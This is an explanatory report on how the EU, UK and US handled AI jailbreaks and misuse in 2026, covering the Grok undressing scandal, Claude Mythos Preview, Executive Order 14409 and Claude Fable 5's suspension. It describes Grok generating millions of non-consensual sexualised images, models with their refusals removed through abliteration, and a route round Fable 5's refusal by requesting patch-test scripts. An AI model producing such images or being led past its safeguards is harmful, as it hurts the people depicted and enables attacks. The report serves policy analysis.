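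None of these deadlines applies to a jailbreak that has harmed nobody. The same is true in California, where companies normally have 15 days to report an incident. Under the Code, news of such a jailbreak may still reach the AI Office, but more slowly. Before releasing a model, a company must send the Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, and it must update that report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons ought to require an update, but the company makes that judgement itself and has no fixed deadline after learning of the jailbreak.

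Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. xAI, which developed Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Its signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Sexual images of real people are not among the four, although signatories are also supposed to look for other risks.

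### The duties that apply in December 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not penalise violations for the first year. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

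Article 15 would have started to apply to most high-risk systems on the same day. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing, incident reports and security for the most capable models (Article 55) | In force and enforceable; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
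| Resistance to attack for systems used in hiring, credit, policing and similar areas (Article 15) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products (Article 15) | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities (Cyber Resilience Act) | In force since 11 September 2026 |

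The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the amendments through Parliament, defending the delays as a way of "establishing legal certainty" while keeping the Act's structure. Article 15 does not yet require anyone to address the weakness that lets a job applicant manipulate a hiring system with a hidden instruction.

### The 24-hour clock for exploited flaws

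The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on hardware and software security, sets the shortest deadlines. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the Act's other duties, such as designing products securely, start in December 2027.

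China's two-day rule covers any flaw a company discovers in its own product. The European duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has already used the flaw, so governments learn of fewer flaws, and at least one attacker already knows about each of them. Dozens of security experts still objected to the draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that governments could use unpatched flaws for surveillance and that hackers would target the reports. The final law lets the national team delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

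It is uncertain whether jailbreaks must be reported under the Act. The Act applies to products, such as a phone app, together with the remote services that make them work, so a chatbot that people use only through a website probably falls outside it. For a chatbot inside a covered product, the broad definition of a vulnerability helps the case for reporting. It includes any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines a cyber threat to include events that harm users or other people.

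The requirement of active exploitation is harder to meet. Someone must have exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, which the Act's preamble describes as a security breach. A user who persuades a chatbot to write malware has broken the provider's terms but hasn't obviously breached its security. A prompt injection that makes an email assistant leak its user's messages fits the description much better. Most jailbreaks therefore probably don't have to be reported, at least until a regulator or court decides otherwise. The preamble also excludes flaws found in good-faith testing from compulsory reporting.

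### What Grok produced, and how researchers counted it

On 29 December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, gave its users a Grok feature for altering photographs. According to The Independent, people could use it to undress someone in a real photo, put them in a bikini or place them in a sexual position. Many users made these requests in public posts, and Grok posted the results publicly. They needed only a short request and an ordinary photo from the internet. The targets included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

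The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made the largest estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had generated. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had generated over 11 days, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million images. The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children.

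With a sample this large, chance could shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on roughly 100 sampled images, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth. Classification is a bigger source of doubt, because the totals depend on what the AI counted as sexualised and how well it judged ages. The CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photos, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million is therefore not a count of victims or of illegal images.

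Two other counts also suggest that the failure was not rare. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the week around New Year. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The three groups used different definitions and periods, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

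X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people afterwards. Reuters also found Grok making sexualised images when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

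### Blocks and investigations

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines joined them within the week. All three restored access by early February, after the company promised better safeguards. A national block can pressure a company, but it protects residents poorly because people abroad can still use Grok to alter photos of them.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two weeks after the feature appeared. It acted under the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires social networks to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and quickly remove any that appears. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

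The Grok case exposed a gap in the Act. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom could investigate X because users shared Grok's pictures there, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is separately investigating whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards, so it can look at how the model was developed as well as what people posted.

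Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already illegal in Britain, and from 6 February it also became an offence to create or request one. Parliament had passed the new offence in June 2025, but it was not yet in force when Ofcom opened its case. Ministers announced that same day that they would bring it into force, so the Grok case probably affected the law's timing more than its content. The offence fits this kind of abuse well because it applies to whoever makes the request, whichever tool they use. Later in February, the government announced plans to extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots. By September, Ofcom was warning platforms that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

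The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X did this for Grok, and whether it sent them a special risk report before deploying Grok's functions, as the law requires for changes that critically affect a platform's risks. The Commission therefore did not need a new law or proof that X had intended the harm.

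Neither regulator had fined X over Grok by the time of its latest public update. Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content in October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts without age checks could sometimes see pornography on X, a problem unrelated to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it immediately. Ofcom had not yet issued provisional findings on the images. The Commission's case was still pending in early December.

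### Europe's ban on "nudification"

The clearest legal consequence of the Grok case was a new ban in the AI Act. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 contained nothing about sexual images. Parliament and the member states added the ban after the scandal and agreed on it in May 2026.

The ban covers AI systems built to make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that a company sells "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second part suits a product like Grok, which has many lawful uses. It requires the developer to take reasonable precautions, but not to make misuse impossible. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking Article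 55.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The two journalists tested ten sites with an AI-generated photo of a nonexistent person. None rejected the photo because of its content, and six displayed a nude version for free. This doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the law protects identifiable people, but testing with a real person's photo could have violated that person's privacy. The journalists suggested a safe harbor for tests that use photos people donate for that purpose. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

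The Commission is also pressing the companies that lead people to these tools. On the same day, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to limit the tools, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Google, Apple and Meta are much easier to supervise than dozens of small sites, some of whose owners are hard to trace.

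### Why regulators moved faster than they do for a jailbreak

UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and the public could not check the result. By contrast, anyone with an X account could see what Grok was doing, and the victims could complain. Officials did not need to estimate a capability gain or decide whether a criminal could repeat the attack, because ordinary users were already harming real people with a feature that X had given them.

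The problem was also easier to fix. A stricter classifier for biology or software bugs blocks students and defenders along with attackers. Very few people have a legitimate reason to undress a stranger in a photo, so a company can refuse almost every such request with little effect on honest users. Some requests will still get through, as Reuters found, but a regulator can reasonably expect a company to block most of them.

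This makes the Grok case a poor guide to how governments would handle a jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon. The evidence for such a jailbreak usually consists of confidential test results, and the first visible victims might be those of an attack. A duty to test before release matters most for these jailbreaks, because officials can't rely on public outrage to alert them.

### Paperwork, delay and vague wording

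Critics complain that standing duties produce documents instead of safety. Signatories of the Code must keep incident reports for at least five years and risk records for at least ten, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Scott and Jahangir (2026), who built an AI tool to search the annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, call the reports "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

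X's reports support the complaint. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the company's three annual reports mentioned Grok, although it was part of the service. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X filed the reports but missed the most important risk. However, because the law required an assessment, the Commission can investigate the omission as a specific failure.

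According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also defends record-keeping on practical grounds, arguing that evidence about an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices a problem. The Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though company lawyers may want to see how it treats the first reports. Where duties seem excessive, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes scaling them to the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

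Slow enforcement is harder to defend. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X over its blue checkmarks, came after a two-year investigation. X has challenged the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. Ofcom argues that a fair process makes a decision hold up afterwards. Companies may also change their products during an investigation. X added its main restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its case, but by then it also faced two national blocks and worldwide publicity, so the change can't be credited to Ofcom alone.

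The third complaint is that companies can't tell what the law requires. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. The phrase "reasonable safety measures" is no clearer, and the Commission published draft guidelines on the new ban only on the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Publishing the guidelines a few months earlier would have helped companies more. But a more exact law would not necessarily work better. The Wassenaar negotiators wrote a detailed technical definition of intrusion software, but it covered researchers' tools, and European companies went on selling spyware.

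## From Claude Mythos Preview to Executive Order 14409, April to June 2026

In April 2026, while European regulators were investigating Grok, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at breaking into software that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, and it worried officials in Washington. Two weeks after the announcement, researchers showed members of the House of Representatives what other models do once someone has removed their refusals. Officials came to treat hacking ability and weak safeguards as one problem, because a model that can hack is much more dangerous to release if its developer can't prevent misuse. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, dealt mostly with hacking ability.

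### What Anthropic showed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-day flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

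The model could also turn flaws into working attacks, known as exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, on flaws that Firefox's developers had already patched in the browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

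Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing software. Other developers could therefore expect the same ability to appear in their models as those models improved at programming.

Outsiders couldn't check most of these claims in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. Britain's AI Security Institute did test the model itself, and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly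 defended networks once it had access to them. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended networks.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The company offered the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted to release models of this class more widely after developing safeguards on a less dangerous model.

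In its update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Jailbreaking such a model could give a novice some of the abilities of a skilled hacker, while jailbreaking an ordinary chatbot might yield a phishing email.

The update also showed that repairs were falling behind discoveries. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview had found 6,202 serious flaws by its own estimate. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, 1,094 of them serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, some without a human check, and the maintainers had patched 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period,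 but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, Anthropic moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

### How far ahead the model was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored similarly on several hacking tests and been released without disaster. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits.

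On that measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploit development was also the ability that had most worried Anthropic's own testers.

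Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Public disclosures of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing had paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. The model's clearer advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of severity, which save the people who check reports a lot of time.

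Attackers who are good at writing exploits benefit most from the time between a flaw becoming known and people installing the patch. Faster patching would therefore help even if Anthropic never lost control of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that other developers would reach Mythos Preview's level in about seven months if they stayed on the earlier trend, so one company's restraint might keep an ability scarce for roughly that long.

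### The demonstration for House members

On 22 April the House Committee on Homeland Security hosted a closed demonstration of "jailbroken" AI for members of both parties. The presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Department of Homeland Security research centre. Two days later the committee posted *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), which includes Politico's report of the event.

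Members could question several American and foreign models, whose names the presenters concealed. The presenters distinguished between "censored" models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, which have built-in protections, and "abliterated" ones, whose refusal mechanism has been switched off. In NCITE's research, users asked one of each kind to plan an attack on America's 250th anniversary celebrations in Washington. The censored model refused, but the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

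These models were abliterated, though the committee called them jailbroken. Abliteration changes the model itself and requires a copy of the weights. A better classifier might stop a jailbreak of ChatGPT, but it would not affect an altered copy on someone's own computer.

The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress, and it "spit out an answer in under three seconds". Gabe Evans said that models without safeguards had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how easy most of the tools were to obtain.

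None of the members Politico quoted announced a new bill. August Pfluger, who called the session "really scary", already had one, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would require the department to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year. The committee had approved it the previous autumn. In March he had also asked the Government Accountability Office to study how extremists could use AI, according to Control Plane's newsletter article *The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026). These proposals predate the demonstration, so it can't have prompted them, though it may have won them support.

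The demonstration was good evidence that models without refusals exist, are easy to get and quickly answer dangerous questions, but weak evidence of how much they help. Politico's report mentions no comparison with a search engine and no expert check of the answers. A fluent answer about building a nuclear bomb may be wrong, and someone with correct instructions would still need to obtain uranium. Control Plane says an organised group could find bomb-making information elsewhere online, but a chatbot might help unstable individuals who would never have managed alone.

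Researchers could measure this capability gain by giving similar groups of people the same planning task, some with a search engine and some with an abliterated model. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. They would have to keep the results confidential, but could tell legislators how large the difference was. Anthropic's Firefox test was a better measure of this kind of gain than the demonstration, because it compared the new model with an older one on the same task.

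### An order cancelled and revived

The Trump administration came into office opposed to Biden-era oversight of AI, but it changed course within a month of the Mythos Preview announcement. On 4 May the New York Times reported that officials were considering government review of new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a possible order that would let companies release models only after they had "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Hassett named Mythos as the first model to raise the problem. The order as signed does not mention Mythos, but Hassett's remarks and the timing are good evidence that the model prompted it. There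 is no similar evidence that the House demonstration did.

Security specialists doubted how much a review could achieve. Rob van der Veer, who founded an AI security project at the software security organisation OWASP, told Goldman that vetting can expose obvious weaknesses, but that engineers should still design systems assuming the model can fail.

The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*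 (2026). The government might have reviewed both companies' models.

Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Others asked why the Treasury Department would lead work on software flaws, which normally falls to CISA and NIST, the federal agencies for cybersecurity and technical standards. Part of Trump's coalition wanted a stronger order, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to make testing mandatory.

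Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The Treasury kept its role, but the period for government access before release fell from 90 days to 30, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The main provisions on AI are in four parts of the order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

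| Section | Provision | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2(d) | The Treasury forms a clearinghouse to find, check and help patch software vulnerabilities | 30 days |
| 3(a) | Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | 60 days |
| 3(b) | Agencies design a voluntary framework for early government access to those models | 60 days |
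| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises a licensing requirement | None |

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The laws it lists include the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that has long worried security researchers. Section 4 adds no protection for good-faith researchers, who still rely on the Justice Department's 2022 policy.

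### Flaws found by AI and flaws in AI

The clearinghouse in section 2(d) handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, but it has no clear role when the flaw is in the AI itself.

| Example | Does section 2(d) cover it? |
|---|---|
| An AI model finds a bug in a web browser | Yes |
| A programming error on a chatbot's website exposes customers' conversations | Yes, because this is an ordinary software flaw |
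| A prompt makes a chatbot write an exploit that it should refuse to write | Probably not, because there is no faulty code to patch |
| Someone removes the refusals from a downloaded model | No |

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, described its subject as "AI discovered vulnerability and patching coordination", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. According to a law firm alert, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the clearinghouse collects AI-generated reports and sends some of them to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's platform for coordinated disclosure. The same centre had published the note on two jailbreaks that worked on eight chatbots. Barton-Cooper and Gleave later proposed a separate clearinghouse for jailbreaks.

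GOLD EAGLE is a fairly good fit for the problem that Glasswing exposed. When several companies scan the same program, a shared system can remove duplicate reports and put the most dangerous flaws first. But maintainers also lacked time to write patches, and section 2(d) provides no money for that. Companies also had legal doubts about taking part. K&L Gates warned in July that the government had not explained how it would keep submissions confidential, and that the main law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire on 30 September.

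### The classified test and the 30 days

Section 3 comes closer to regulating AI models. Its test for a "covered frontier model" measures hacking ability, so a model that could help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The section also does not require anyone to test how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks. Officials may test this while they have access to the model, as CAISI already does under its agreements with developers.

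The 30 days end on the date a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. A company that planned to give banks and software firms access on 1 September could give the government access from 2 August. The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. If officials found a serious weakness, section 3 would give them no power to stop the release.

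Section 3(c) rules out using section 3 to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it doesn't remove officials' powers under other laws. Later in June the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Claude Fable 5.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that the framework covers only closed models and expressly avoids restricting open ones after release. The framework therefore does not address abliterated models like those the House members saw.

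There is good reason to keep the test itself secret, since publishing it could show attackers what a model can do and let developers train for it. These concerns apply much less to the rules on who takes part and how. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system.

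### Policy by phone call, and the case for voluntary terms

*AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), criticised how the White House was making decisions. They were writing on 26 May, after the cancelled ceremony and before the signing. (Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, according to an author's note in Lawfare.) They considered the draft about as mild as a serious response could be, yet a few last-minute calls had stopped it. They argued that without a settled process, officials would still seek access to models, but privately and on terms that changed from case to case. When an AI-based attack came, they argued, a White House under pressure would improvise and probably overreach.

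Frazier and Rozenshtein also took the objections seriously, but thought the drawbacks were worth accepting. A 90-day review would delay participating companies while others released their models. CAISI might not have enough staff, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some companies over others, which leaves the rest less prepared for new attacks.

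The June signing resolved their complaint that there was no order, and the shorter review period reduced one of the burdens. The signing did less to fix the process, because Trump had dropped and revived the policy within two weeks, and the agencies then wrote its most important details in private, with comments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a draft.

The administration defends voluntary terms by arguing that heavy regulation would slow American companies while China catches up, and that officials can secure computer systems faster by working with the companies that build the models. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes Sacks defending the signed order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made a similar case for cooperation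 on 29 September, when the White House announced a further order and an agreement with industry.

Anthropic's conduct gives this argument some support, since the company restricted Mythos Preview and briefed officials about it before any order existed. But a voluntary system works least well for careless or hurried developers, because they can stay out. Senator Bernie Sanders objected for this reason that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans."

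Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had the opposite worry. He called the voluntarism a "fiction" and expected officials to use the framework to gain more control over AI. Companies had some reason to agree, because the administration had already labelled Anthropic a national security threat after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Anthropic was challenging that decision in court. A developer can refuse to give the government early access without breaking the order, but the government buys its products and can restrict its exports.

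## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and withdrew it three days later. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. When the news reached the White House, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from the model. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone. Officials, Anthropic and an outside expert who read the researchers' report disagreed about how dangerous the finding was and whether it was a jailbreak.

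| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells White House officials and the Treasury Secretary about the finding |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
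| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

Some aggregator sites reported that Fable 5 returned on 18 June with nationality checks, but according to Anthropic's timeline, it stayed offline until 1 July.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers), the request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). At least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

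Anthropic set the classifiers to block more than dangerous requests. It regards some hacking requests as plainly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as finding the vulnerabilities in a program, which either a defender or an attacker might ask for. Beyond these, the classifiers also block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should therefore reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and on 30 June it put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in that category.

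When a company blocks a wide margin of harmless requests, people have more chances to get a blocked request answered, and each success looks like a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, other public models could find the flaws in the Amazon report without any bypass. A regulator who only counted jailbreaks would therefore rate Fable 5 as less safe than a competing model that had no block on the task.

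Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and private testers attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak of the model's hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's statement. But CNAS, citing documentation Anthropic had published, reports that UK AISI had already developed a more limited jailbreak, for single exchanges, within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't make any model immune to jailbreaks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had also told the government about the release date several times without hearing an objection.

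### What the researchers found

Most of what the public knows about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. Anthropic gave her a copy of the report and asked for her opinion. She described the report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs.

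The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its repairs into scripts that test whether a patch works.

A script that tests a patch usually has to try to trigger the flaw, so running it on an unpatched program can show that the flaw is exploitable. This probably explains why Moussouris describes test scripts, while Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

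Anthropic repeated the tasks with less capable models.

| What Fable 5 did in the report | Weaker models that did the same in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| Identified a number of software vulnerabilities | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7 |

Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese open-weight model, so no American order could cut off attackers' access to it. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model that nobody had treated as a national security problem.

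These results are good evidence that the researchers obtained nothing an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. A task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to show whether the technique would have unlocked the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. To find out, testers would have to try it on difficult, unpublished flaws and compare the results with those of Opus 4.8 and an unrestricted Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but its account describes no such comparison. The government also ran its own tests, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), but the official gave no results.

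Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the company changed them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But the US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made the company do more. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one technique. Both come from parties to the dispute, and neither is a published CAISI evaluation.

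### How the finding reached the White House

Amazon's researchers told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure requires. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved, the finding reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

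At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. It isn't clear what they reported. CNAS says researchers at several companies jailbroke the model, while Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Fortune could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

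CAISI was an obvious place to send the report, since its staff could have tried the technique on several companies' models. Instead, a chief executive took the finding to a cabinet member, and Commerce issued its order about a day later. That left very little time to find out whether the technique gave any capability gain.

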